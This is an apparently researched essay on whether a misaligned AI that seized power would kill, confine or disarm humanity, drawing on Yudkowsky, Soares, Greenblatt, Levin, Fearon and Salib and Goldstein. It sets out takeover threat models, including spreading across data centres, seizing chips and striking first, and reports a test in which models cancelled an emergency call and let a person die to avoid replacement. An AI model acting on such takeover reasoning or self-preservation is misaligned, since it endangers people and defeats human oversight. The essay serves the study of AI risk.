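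An AI could guard humans harshly or gently, and harsher guarding is generally more secure. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that needs humans for some odd purpose. They point out that letting humans run around is not the most efficient way to keep them, and compare the likely result to a factory farm for hens. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* gives the example of an AI that separates people so that they can't kill one another. Separation would also prevent them from organising against the AI. If an AI counts a person in solitary confinement as having fully survived, s stays at 1 while p falls, so the AI would prefer confining people to leaving them free. Only an AI that cares how people live would have a reason to accept more risk in exchange for a gentler arrangement.

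### An AI that wants little

The calculation so far assumes that each extra galaxy is worth as much to the AI as the one before, which isn't true for every goal. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* notes that an agent that maximises something will often want to control everything, but need not if its goals are easy to satisfy or concern only the near future.

An AI whose goals need only the output of one power station would lose nothing it cared about if humans took the rest of the solar system, so L is zero for any loss that leaves the station running. Feeding people would not set back its goals either, because they live on resources it has no use for. Even very faint care would then be enough for it to let humans live. It could also use almost everything it owns for guarding without giving up anything it cares about, whereas an AI that always wants more would put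 no more into guarding than human survival was worth to it.

The power station itself is the exception. If people can shut the station down, L goes back to 1, and an AI that wants very little has as strong a reason to kill them as one that wants the whole universe.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would be so easily satisfied. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* they point out that a person wants only so much oxygen but can always want the world to be better. They argue that someone with both wishes is never completely satisfied, and that one such open-ended preference among millions would be enough to make an AI want all the resources it could get. They also imagine an AI that wants only to paint a particular car red. After painting it, the AI could still spend energy on making extra sure that the car was red, and on defences to stop anyone from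 ever painting it blue.

The red-car AI shows that an AI with a modest goal can still have a security motive. It already has what it wants, so it can only improve its chance of keeping it. People might paint the car blue, and even if they had no interest in the car, they might build a rival AI that did. If the red-car AI values human survival at a billionth of its goal, it will tolerate a one-in-a-trillion risk to the car to keep people alive, but not a one-in-a-million risk. Its modest goal does help people in one way, because the AI can use all its spare resources to reduce the risk before it has to choose between their survival and the car's safety.

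Goals of this kind may not be far-fetched. According to Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, developers might find some unintended AI motives easy to satisfy, and the most notable candidate is a desire for high scores. If an AI wants a grader to rate its behaviour highly, the developers can have the grader do so. This stops being a solution once AIs are vastly more powerful than humanity, according to the same post. A score-seeking AI that has taken over no longer depends on people for high scores, because it can set its own, but people might still take them away.

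An AI that cares only about the near future has little reason to fear a rival that humans would need thirty years to build, because the loss would come after the period it cares about. But it also has more reason to avoid delay. Greenblatt notes that a very small motivation to spare people wouldn't protect them from industrial expansion if the AI were so impatient that waiting a month would lose it more than a millionth of what it valued. If r is 10⁻⁶ and c is 10⁻⁹, the AI would let people die to save time, even if it had nothing to fear from them. Greenblatt adds that most kinds of impatience make takeover less likely, because an impatient AI gains less from taking over and has more reason to accept a deal from humans.

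### An AI that refuses to kill

A rule against killing changes the calculation more than any plausible amount of care. If the rule is strict, the AI must choose the best option that doesn't involve killing, no matter how dangerous people are. A strong reluctance can have the same effect. Suppose killing everyone carries a penalty K in the AI's preferences, on top of the loss of c. The most the AI could gain by killing is everything it has, which is 1, plus the resources it would keep using to support people. If K is larger than that sum, even the insecure AI in the table keeps people alive, and it would do so if c were zero.

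One commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* gave a reason to expect something close to such a rule. An AI with messy values, loosely inspired by human culture, might respect the boundaries of other beings without caring about humans in particular. It would not want to create people if there were none, but it would leave existing people alone, as it would a race of octopus people. The commenter also expected this restraint to survive self-improvement, because an AI with such principles would not build a successor that ignored them, even if the successor then had to pass up things of value. As the commenter recognised, this depends on the first AI's principles, and an AI that saw nothing wrong with wiping out humanity would pass that on too.

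Nearly every human society forbids killing but allows it in self-defence. An AI that learned both the rule and the exception from human culture would be restrained from killing people who were merely in its way, but might consider itself free to kill people who threatened it, because the exception covers only killing for security.

A rule against killing, even one without exceptions, could still leave people badly off. An insecure AI bound by it will look for other ways to reduce the risk, which could mean locking people up or keeping them sedated. It could also stop them from having children. The last human would then die of old age in little more than a century, which is extinction by Greenblatt's 300-year definition, even though the AI would have killed nobody.

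## The risk that humans build a rival AI

Of all the things people might do after a takeover, building a rival AI is the most likely to take everything from the AI in power. In *But why would the AI kill us?* Soares gives this as another reason for an AI to kill people, besides using the energy in their bodies and their planet. He argues that if humans have just built one superintelligence, they could build another unless they were stopped. People alone might stand no chance against the first one, but the second could be a real opponent. He therefore expects an AI to find it easier to take people apart for materials than to make all its infrastructure robust against whatever they build next, or to monitor people who would try to evade the monitors.

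This reasoning depends on the claims that survivors of a takeover could still build a superintelligence and that removing this ability would be harder for the AI than killing them. Soares supports the second claim by comparing killing people with hardening infrastructure and with pervasive monitoring. Both of those alternatives leave people with their computers, and he doesn't compare killing people with taking the computers away.

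### What the builders would need

An AI that wanted to prevent a rival would face much the same problem as governments that wanted to halt AI development. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to halt development. Barnett and Soares both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Barnett's list of obstacles is a good guide to what surviving humans might still have for building a rival.

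Humans would almost certainly not have chip factories after a takeover. A handful of plants make nearly all high-end AI chips, and these plants rely on a few suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. New manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature. An AI could seize or destroy these plants, and nobody could rebuild them in secret.

Chips that already exist are harder to account for. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which an AI could take over early. But smugglers leave no records of what they sell, and some states may keep chips at secret military sites. Barnett worries about the absolute number of missing chips, since even a small share of the world's stock could be enough for a serious AI project. The hidden stock would shrink over the years as chips failed and nobody could replace them.

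The AI could detect a large project by its electricity use, but not a small one. Tens of thousands of chips use as much power as a town. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common type in AI data centres, uses about ten kilowatts, which a diesel generator could supply.

Knowledge of how to build AI would survive best, because the methods are in published papers and on many hard disks. Barnett notes that few researchers can currently advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit them for a secret programme unnoticed. An AI could detain those researchers, but others could learn from the papers given enough time.

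The builders would also need time and secrecy, which are difficult to combine. A small project is easier to hide but takes longer, which gives the AI more chances to find it. Suppose the AI has a 20% chance of discovering a hidden laboratory each year. A ten-year project then has about an 11% chance of finishing undetected, and a thirty-year project has about a 0.1% chance.

### How fast the task gets easier

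A hidden project might take one year or thirty, depending mainly on how much computing it needs. Computing is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations performed in training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had generally guessed that the number was higher.

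That number falls as researchers find more efficient methods. To estimate how fast, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C. They related C to training operations, F, by the equation C = k log F + b, where k is how much a model gains from more computing and b is the quality of its methods. They measured k on three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family shared a training recipe and differed in size. They estimated k at 0.168 and the yearly rise in b at 0.297, so the operations needed to reach a given score fall by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

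After five years at that rate, a run that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ / 6⁵, or about 1.3 × 10²². The table shows the same calculation for slower rates. It also shows how long the run would take on one server with eight H100s, assuming each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice.

| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after five years | Time on eight H100s |
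|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | about 990 years |
| 2× | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | about 31 years |
| 3× | 4.1 × 10²³ | about 4 years |
| 6× | 1.3 × 10²² | about 46 days |

Within five years at the sixfold rate, hardware that fits in a cellar could run a project that today would occupy 25,000 H100s for nearly four months. At a twofold rate, reaching that point would take a generation.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' range runs from no gain to fiftyfold, mostly because the three Llama families gave different values of k. They also had too little data to test whether efficiency improves as fast for small training runs, such as a cellar project's, as for large ones. Barnett cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year. A rate of 60× can't last long, since after five years a single H100 could reproduce a frontier model in a few minutes. A comment under *catch up algorithmic progress might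 actually be 60 per year* attributes the high estimate to a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used enormous amounts of computing to make up for inefficient methods.

More recent data suggests that progress has sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that since early 2026 OpenAI's models have improved at predicting text about seven times faster than they did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs may explain part of this. Still, an AI that took power a few years from now would probably face people who already knew far more efficient methods than those of 2025.

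Some readers of Kaplan's article drew a similar conclusion about human governments. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worried that international agreements based on monitoring large clusters might soon fail, because smaller, unmonitored clusters would be enough to develop dangerous capabilities. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing those capabilities require. A claim about "most" Claude models doesn't rule out that the strongest ones used more. He calculated that if Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, it might still take 10²⁶ with the improvements found in 2026.

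### Catching up with an AI that has moved on

A copy of a 2026 model would be too weak to contest control of the world, so it would not be a rival AI. To build a rival, the survivors would have to match the AI that defeated them, which would have been improving since then with nearly all the world's chips.

One commenter under Soares's post made a rough guess at how large the AI's lead could be, suggesting that software might become about a hundred million times more efficient within six months of AI fully automating AI research. The commenter did not take this part of the forecast very seriously. But if it were right, survivors who made software six times more efficient each year would need more than ten years to repeat what the AI had done in six months.

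Another commenter argued that later human-built AIs would matter to a superintelligence only if intelligence had a limit somewhat above the human level. The first AI would quickly reach that limit and stop improving, so a later one could catch up. Without a limit, the commenter thought, Soares's argument applies only to the transition, before any AI is fully dominant.

Even if there is a limit to how capable AI software can get, and a rival's software matched that of the AI in power, the two would not be equally powerful. The rival would start on a few hidden chips, while the AI in power would have the data centres, factories and weapons. To win, the rival would probably need to find a flaw that let it take over much of that machinery. This is conceivable, so the risk never falls quite to zero.

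### Progress without laboratories

The calculations above assume that survivors could keep making discoveries at the rate of today's industry. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides some evidence that they could do part of this work. It catalogues 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the computing used in the research that introduced each one. About half needed no more operations than OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100 GPUs.

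This result probably makes research in hiding look easier than it would be. Barnett counted only the experiments that the inventors published, which leaves out their failures, and he often left out later tests of whether an idea held up in larger models. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computing, the number of operations also grew about 2.5 times a year. On that trend, the typical innovation in 2028 would need the equivalent of about a thousand H100s. People in hiding might find that others had already made most of the discoveries that need little computing.

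Large-scale computing may also make possible the discoveries that themselves take little computing. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model progress in algorithms as depending on investment in computing, so less investment means less progress. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts more weight on improvements that don't depend on scale, and argues that even the strictest hardware controls would not stop progress in language models. Both views could be right if research done in hiding still made progress, but much more slowly. The table shows how much a slower rate would matter.

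Chinese laboratories offer a mild version of the same experiment, since they have fewer chips than their American competitors but can learn from them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the American lead. That would be a modest setback, but these laboratories have large staffs and data centres and can work openly, so their example is weak evidence of how a few fugitives with one server would fare.

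Researchers increasingly have AI to help them too. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that an outside review found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. A co-founder said that AI was speeding up the company's research, though he found it hard to say how much. Survivors would lose that help unless they had kept a copy of a capable model.

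### A rival that is already on a hard disk

Keeping a copy would not be difficult. Developers of open models release the weights (the numbers that training produces) for anyone to download. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized hard disk. Barnett points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running the finished model takes only a few. A survivor who had the weights could skip training, the most conspicuous part of building a rival AI.

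An open model from before the takeover would be weaker than the AI that won, but it could still help its owners with research. If it were good enough to automate AI research, it might discover more efficient methods without any large training run. The people hiding it could use it as a starting point for a rival, even if they were not experts themselves.

The AI's own weights could be a better starting point for a rival. Developers save many intermediate versions of a model during training, spread across many chips, and Barnett calls verifying that every copy of a model is gone an unsolved problem. An AI that had escaped from a laboratory would have to consider whether someone there had kept an earlier version of it. People with the hardware to run that version and the time to retrain it could start from a model close to the AI they wanted to defeat.

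No search could completely rule out a hidden copy of a rival AI, because a disk in a drawer uses no power and sends no signals. If everyone were dead, nobody could run it. This is probably the best argument for killing humans to prevent a rival AI, but it is weaker than it looks because the disk is also harmless if its owner has no suitable chips, and chips are easier to find than copies of a file.

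### Taking the machines or killing the people

An AI in power could look for rival AI projects using several of the methods that Barnett and others have proposed for human governments. Satellite images, records of chip sales and patterns of electricity use can reveal large data centres. Internet providers can look for the unusual traffic that results from spreading a training run over many small sites, though a competent adversary might disguise it. These methods work well for finding big projects but poorly for finding a single server with its own generator.

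An AI that had taken over would avoid many of the problems governments face in enforcing limits on AI. Barnett worries about rival powers refusing inspections, companies lobbying against limits, and voters who have come to depend on AI. Governments would also want to keep the economic benefits of AI, so they would need monitoring that can tell permitted uses of a chip from forbidden ones. As a last resort, Barnett writes, states could disconnect their chips and let inspectors confirm it, but they would lose those benefits. For an AI that runs its own economy on its own machines, taking away people's chips would be the obvious first step, and it would remove the need to monitor how people use them.

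The AI could go further and take away most electronics, which would also deal with many of the hidden disks, but many people might then die unless the AI fed them. An AI that cared a little about people would therefore have a reason to start with gentler measures, such as closing the chip factories.

Killing humans has the advantage of being permanent, while disarmament has to last as long as people do, through generations who may forget why their ancestors lost and try again. But killing is less effective against the group most likely to succeed, a team in a hidden laboratory. If the AI can't find the laboratory to confiscate its chips, it can't send machines to kill the staff either. It would need a method that reaches people wherever they are, such as an engineered disease. Nearly all the people this killed would have been no danger to the AI, and a team with a sealed shelter and its own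 power supply would be among the most likely to survive.

Other AIs may also be rivals. Ho and colleagues found that several leading developers were within a year of one another, and more likely within a few months, so the AI that took over might have close competitors already running. Barnett describes systems that could acquire computing power, copy themselves to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. Such a system might outlive its makers, because killing humans would deprive it of human helpers but leave its chips intact.

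Seizing chips, by contrast, works against all of these rivals, whoever built them. An AI that feared competitors would therefore have reason to seize the world's computing power whether or not it killed anyone. By the time it considered killing people to prevent a rival, it would already have taken most of what they needed to build one, so killing them could only reduce the remaining risk.

### When the remaining risk is large enough

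The risk of losing to a rival AI built by humans is the product of three chances: that people hide enough hardware, that they finish a rival before the AI finds them, and that the rival then wins. Suppose disarmament, which includes taking people's computers, cuts the first chance to one in a hundred and the second to one in a thousand. Suppose also that the AI values human survival at a billionth of everything it could control, and that a victorious rival would take everything. If we ignore the small amount of resources needed for inspections and any danger to the AI from killing people, it will spare them whenever the rival's chance of winning is below one in 10,000. If people had kept their computers, and so were certain to have enough hardware and had a one-in-ten chance of finishing a rival, its chance of winning would have to be below one in a hundred million for the AI to spare them.

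So for an AI that has a long lead and owns nearly all the world's industry, the threat of a rival is a reason to disarm people rather than kill them. A project hidden in a cellar would face too many obstacles to have anywhere near a one in 10,000 chance of winning. The main exception is an AI that cannot rule out a flaw in its defences that a much weaker rival could exploit.

For an insecure AI, the same threat can be a reason to kill people. If a human-built rival would have a one-in-ten chance of winning, the remaining risk is one in a million, which is a thousand times what human survival is worth to an AI with this much care. But the AI may still need people, because it needs new chips and may not have robots that can run the factories. The engineers who run them are also among the people best able to help build a rival, and killing them would cut off the AI's supply of chips. The case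 for killing is strongest after machines have replaced those engineers but before the AI's lead is large enough to make a human-built rival hopeless. If automation and a decisive lead come at about the same time, that period might last only weeks.

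## Sabotage and resistance while the AI can still be defeated

People could defeat an AI that had only just taken power, even without help from a rival AI. For some time they would still work in the power stations and data centres it ran on, and some would still command aircraft and missiles. They could cut off its electricity, disconnect its networks or bomb its machines. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, cite a study in which researchers at RAND argue that stopping a rogue AI might mean shutting down the internet worldwide.

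An AI can make itself harder to stop by running in many data centres. If it runs in only one, it stops when that building loses power. If it runs in ten, and people have an independent, even chance of knocking out each one, the chance that they knock out all ten is about one in a thousand. The attacks would not be independent if all ten sites relied on the same electricity grid or the same repair crews, so the AI would also benefit from having its own generators and robots that could fix them.

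An AI that takes power is in most danger from people when its intentions have become obvious and they still control much of what could stop it. Before the takeover, people control nearly everything but may not realise that they are in a conflict, and years afterwards they know but have little left to fight with.

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, would call such an AI moderately powerful because it could win or lose a fight with humanity. This range resembles the one Bales described, and they expect systems in it to be the main kind for some time. One commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* wrote that the first AI to try to eradicate humanity may well fail. A later, stronger AI could then face people who had survived one attempt and were watching for the next.

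### Why neither side can promise peace

Fighting harms both sides, so there should usually be a settlement that would leave both better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) gives two main reasons why rational states sometimes fight anyway. States have private information about their strength and reasons to misrepresent it, and they sometimes cannot commit to keeping a deal.

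His simplest example of a commitment problem is a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to keep the peace. Repeated dealings don't help, because whoever trusts the wrong person may be dead before the next round.

The same problem arises between states when striking first gives a large advantage. Let F be the chance that one side wins if it attacks first, and D the chance that it wins if it has to defend. Let a and b be what war costs the two sides, as shares of what they are fighting over. No peace can enforce itself when

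**F − D > a + b**

If an AI would win 80% of the time by striking first but only 30% of the time if people struck first, striking first raises its chance of winning by 50 percentage points. Peace can then hold only if the two sides' combined losses from fighting would equal at least half the value of everything at stake.

Fearon's account of preventive war adds the passage of time. Suppose people and an AI are dividing resources worth 1 this year and 10 over all years together, with later years counting for less. People would have a 70% chance of winning a war today, but only a 10% chance from next year onwards. War would reduce each side's payoff by 1.

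If people fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If they wait, the most the AI can offer them this year is all of the year's resources, worth 1. From next year it can take everything, because a war would then be worth only 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 to them. So they fight now. A permanent deal giving people two-thirds of everything would be better for both sides, since the AI can expect only 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 from a war today. But nothing would stop the AI from demanding more once it had grown stronger.

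Fearon stresses that a declining side fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept after its rival has grown stronger. People in this example fight for that reason, not because they expect the AI to attack them later. An AI with no wish to harm anyone could therefore still face an attempt to shut it down, because it could not prove that it would be content with its present share once it could take more.

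*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies this reasoning to humans and AIs of roughly human-level power. Humans are the declining side because AI systems improve as developers use more data and computing, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may eventually improve themselves. People may want to strike before AIs gain more power, and an AI that foresees this may strike first. Some compromises are also unstable because they shift power. For example, an AI that accepts an off-switch is weaker in every later dispute, as are people who give one up.

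Fearon's other explanation for war, private information, also applies. In 1904 Japan was stronger than Russia believed, but it could not convince the Russians without revealing how it planned to win, which might have spoiled the plan. An AI that could disable a country's defences would face a similar problem, because a convincing demonstration would show people which weaknesses to repair. Goldstein also expects people to be overconfident, because many doubt that an AI could be an independent opponent.

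War is still avoidable. Fearon notes that even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, they did not reason that someone was bound to attack regardless of diplomacy. Fear of Russia's growing strength made German leaders more willing to risk war, but he doubts that this fear caused the war by itself. A rising power can also sometimes preserve peace by giving up some of its new strength. Goldstein suggests, among other things, capping how fast AI capabilities grow, because gradual shifts in power are easier to bargain over than sudden ones.

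An AI that gains strength every month also has a reason to put off a fight, because its chances improve while it waits. But it could strike early if it fears that people will move against it first. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models this fear as a game in which people either trust an AI or try to shut it down first, while the AI either cooperates or fights. If the AI has no net reason to prefer cooperation, the only equilibrium is conflict. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) replies that early violence would less often be the single best option for an AI with a credible route to independence away from Earth. The trust problem remains, because people could change their minds about letting the AI leave, and the AI could not prove that it would pass up a chance to take over.

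### What the AI gains by attacking

Salib and Goldstein put the conflict into a game in which each side can attack the other or ignore it.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People ignore AI** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AI and people are in a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs here are invented, and only their order matters. If people ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000.

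Mild care would not change the result. Suppose the AI's attack would kill everyone, and the AI values human survival at a billionth of the 6,000 that peace would produce. Its care then lowers the value of attacking by 0.000006. For the AI to prefer leaving humans alone regardless of what they did, its care would have to lower that value by more than 2,000, a third of what peace would produce.

But an attack in this game doesn't have to kill anyone. A human attack includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely, and an AI attack includes anything that stops people from pursuing their goals. Salib and Goldstein argue that whoever attacks should disable the other side permanently, because a partial attack invites retaliation. For instance, an AI that killed only the chief executive who tried to switch it off would face a much larger coalition. This gives the AI a reason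 to make people permanently powerless, but a reason to kill them only if nothing less would work.

Salib and Goldstein say that someone could reasonably model the conflict with different payoffs, as an assurance game, in which each side prefers peace as long as it expects the other to keep it. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve. They also explain why a dispute with one company could become a conflict with humanity. The company gets most of the benefit of shutting down a faulty AI, but the AI's retaliation could fall on anyone it expected to side with the company, including governments. Threatening to punish the AI would not deter it, since it already expects people to shut it down.

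Goldstein's theory of war between AI and humanity covers only the period in which either side could lose. One commenter under *Will AI and humanity go to war*, the forum post that introduces his paper, objected to the whole approach. The commenter had always pictured an AI catastrophe as something like a hurricane or an asteroid, with which nobody can negotiate. Goldstein largely agrees where the AI is vastly stronger than humanity, a case he compares to people stepping on anthills.

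### Models that face replacement

Although AI as a whole is growing stronger, a particular model may be a declining power. Salib and Goldstein note that a company would much rather run a system whose goals overlap 80% with its own than one whose goals overlap 40%, so it has every reason to replace a 40% system with an 80% one. The older model's best chance to resist comes before it is replaced. That gives it the motive for preventive war that Fearon describes, even if later AIs could wait without losing their chance.

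In 2025 Anthropic tested how models behave in roughly this position. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the researchers simulated a company in which the model faced replacement and monitored emergency alerts. An executive named Kyle became trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, which set off an automatic call to the emergency services that the model could cancel. On average, the models cancelled the call and left him to die about 60% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 did so 94% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 always accepted its replacement.

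Language models tend to rank human lives highly when researchers ask them to compare outcomes. The Kyle test shows that this ranking does not reliably restrain a model when a person's survival conflicts with the model's own continued operation, which is evidence against relying on what a model says it values. The result is consistent with other tests that Salib and Goldstein cite, in which models deceived people or hid their goals to avoid being changed.

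We can learn much less from the test about how strongly a model cares. In the simulation, the model could expect almost certain replacement if it let the alert through. A model that valued Kyle's life at a tenth of its own continued operation would cancel the alert, because it would consider its replacement ten times worse than his death. The same model would save him if doing so carried only a 1% risk of replacement. An AI that had taken power would often face small risks like this, so we cannot use the percentages from this test to predict what it would do.

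The researchers designed an extreme scenario to find the limits of bad behaviour, and the models may not have treated Kyle as a real person. The models also dated from 2025, and developers have since replaced them with much more capable ones. The difference between 94% and zero may be the most useful result, because it shows that models with similar abilities can differ in how much priority they give their own survival when they face the same choice.

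### Would killing people help?

Christiano thinks a weak AI might kill many people during a takeover. It might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threats, or kill people because it found it hard to be sure they were harmless while alive.

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity as a whole has to worry about counter-moves such as a missile launch, sabotage or a competing AI. Once the AI has enough robots to do without people, killing humans would, in the commenter's view, make every later step of its plan simpler and less dependent on what they do. The commenter thought an AI could comfortably leave humanity alive only if it had become overwhelmingly powerful very quickly.

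Greenblatt is less convinced, partly because coups usually kill a very small share of a country's population, and the plotters often do best by avoiding bloodshed. The commenter had already called this a weak comparison, because plotters need people to rule over and an AI does not. Greenblatt answered that some countries get most of their wealth from minerals, so their rulers need few citizens, yet coups there do not normally lead to mass killing. Another participant replied that such rulers still have to sell the minerals abroad, and that other countries impose sanctions on regimes that murder their people. An AI with its own factories would not need to sell anything.

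The reply about sanctions explains why a ruler might show restraint after a coup, but plotters also have a reason for restraint during one. They rarely have enough soldiers to fight the whole army, so they win if most officers and officials stay out of it, and a massacre would give those people a reason to resist. An AI that did not yet have enough robots to win an open war would be in the same position. The coup comparison is therefore fairly good while an AI still needs people not to resist, and gets worse as the AI becomes able to win however they respond.

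Greenblatt also argues that an AI can gain power gradually, as in the scenario forecast *AI 2027*. In that scenario, killing most people at the end made almost no difference to whether the AIs kept control, because they had already won. Killing large numbers of people any earlier would have made the outcome more uncertain and provoked a stronger response, while the AIs could have just kept building up power instead.

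An AI deciding whether to kill people for its own safety has to compare the danger of the attempt with the danger of leaving them alive. Suppose people have a 5% chance of overthrowing the AI if it leaves them alone, while the survivors of a mass killing would have a 1% chance. The killing then makes the AI safer only if the chance that the attempt provokes a response that defeats it is below about 4%. A weak AI is in more danger from living people, but its attempt to kill them is also more likely to fail.

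Mild care for humans is far too weak to affect a comparison between risks of this size, so the main protection people have in this period is that killing them may be bad tactics.

The AI also needs enough time to be patient. A commenter who expected several misaligned AIs to exist at once pointed out that each would have to worry about the others taking over first, which makes a risky plan more attractive. Greenblatt also thinks the number of AIs matters, because even if most rogue AIs would gain nothing from mass death, having many in different situations makes it more likely that at least one would. The commenter who feared counter-moves thought the number of AIs mattered much less than the power of the strongest one.

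It is also unclear how much safer each additional death would make the AI. Greenblatt asks whether killing 90% of people would give a takeover a better chance of success than killing 30%. An army or a power company might stop functioning after losing a third of its staff, in which case killing more people would add little. But a few people in control of a missile base could still be dangerous, and killing 90% of people at random would not reliably kill them, so an AI worried about particular weapons would do better to seize them.

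### Few deaths or nearly everyone

In his response to Greenblatt, Levin expects either very few people or nearly everyone to die. He thinks people would fight back if AI-driven industry were about to boil the oceans. Either they would defeat the AI before it had a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to end the resistance.

He argues that billions would die merely as a by-product only if the AI disarmed humanity almost instantly and had an odd balance of preferences. It would have to care enough about people to choose a non-lethal takeover, which would probably take more effort, but too little to mind billions of deaths afterwards. This seems less odd if the non-lethal takeover is also safer for the AI, as Greenblatt suggests it often is. The AI would then not need to care about people at all to avoid killing them at first, and could stay indifferent to what happened to them later.

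Second, Levin expects armies, hospitals, electricity grids and supply chains either to hold long enough for people to defeat a hostile superintelligence, or to collapse and leave nothing to prevent extermination. In a pandemic, hospitals and drug factories greatly reduce deaths, but deaths can rise more than tenfold if patients overwhelm the hospitals. Similarly, an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses, and then massacres may follow quickly.

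He compares the result to airliner accidents. The great majority kill nobody. Of those that kill at least one person, about half kill everyone on board, and only a few kill a middling share, because very few combinations of speed and angle would let about half the passengers survive. Likewise, he thinks only a narrow range of AI abilities and intentions would lead to about half of humanity dying. Within a few decades of the first nuclear weapon, humans had far more destructive power than they needed to destroy a city, and he sees no reason why a superintelligence should stop at just enough power to kill some people.

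The comparison with airliners is weaker than the argument about defences. Passengers on one aircraft all go through the same crash, but eight billion people live in very different places and would not all face the same danger at once. Disasters can also stop partway even when every defence has failed. Medieval Europe had no effective medicine against the Black Death, yet roughly half to two-thirds of its people survived. Levin's scenario differs because a superintelligence could deliberately keep going. His argument is therefore strongest where the AI has decided to exterminate people and has the means to finish, but it gives less reason to expect the AI to make that decision.

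Goldstein gives another reason why a conflict between humans and an AI might become a total war. Human enemies sometimes keep a war limited because both have civilians, cities and borders, and each spares the other's in the hope that the other will do the same. An AI may have no civilians whom people could spare in return. Its data centres may also be inside human cities, so people could not easily attack it without killing other people. He models the choice as a game in which both sides would prefer a limited war, but each fights a total war if it expects the other to. They may well fight a total war if they have no familiar limits to agree on.

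Levin also doubts that a hostile AI would calculate as carefully as most of this debate assumes. He reads current evidence as showing that an AI that defies people is usually hallucinating, acting in a disordered way or playing a consciously malicious character. A future AI might become set on killing everyone even at great risk to itself. Tactical reasons for sparing people would then protect them less, because an AI that weighs risks poorly may not recognize that trying to kill everyone is a bad plan.

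### The estimates

Greenblatt and Levin have both given numerical estimates for these arguments. Their estimates are judgements, because nobody has observed an AI takeover. Greenblatt's apply only if misaligned AIs take over.

| Cause of death | How many die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| The takeover, if expansion has not caused extinction | About 25% of people on average | 5% |
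| The AI wants people dead or drastically altered | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
| All causes | About 50% of people on average | About 25% |

Greenblatt's estimates roughly add up. The 5% for the takeover applies only to the 85% of cases in which industrial expansion has not already killed everyone, so it contributes about 4 percentage points. Adding 15 for industrial expansion and 4 for an AI that wants people dead gives 23, which he rounds to 25. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 points and brings total expected deaths to about half of humanity.

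Greenblatt's figures for the takeover imply many outcomes of the kind that Levin considers unlikely. If a quarter of people die on average and everyone dies in 5% of cases, then about 21% of people die on average in the other 95%. That average could combine many takeovers that kill almost nobody with a few that kill most people, and Greenblatt says that either could happen.

Levin gives a 29% chance that humanity goes extinct or that only a tiny fraction survives, in zoo-like conditions. He gives an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills more than 1% but less than 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills less than 1%. These three figures also cover futures in which no AI takes over, so they can't be compared directly with Greenblatt's. If an AI does take over, Levin puts the expected share of people killed at about 89%.

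He does not say how likely he thinks a takeover is, but one can reproduce his result by assuming that every takeover falls into his first two groups and that the middle group loses half of humanity on average. Takeovers then make up 37% of futures, and expected deaths across all futures are 29% plus half of 8%, or 33%. Dividing 33 by 37 gives 89%. On the same assumption, a takeover would leave humanity extinct or nearly so about 78% of the time, while Greenblatt's figure for complete extinction is 25%.

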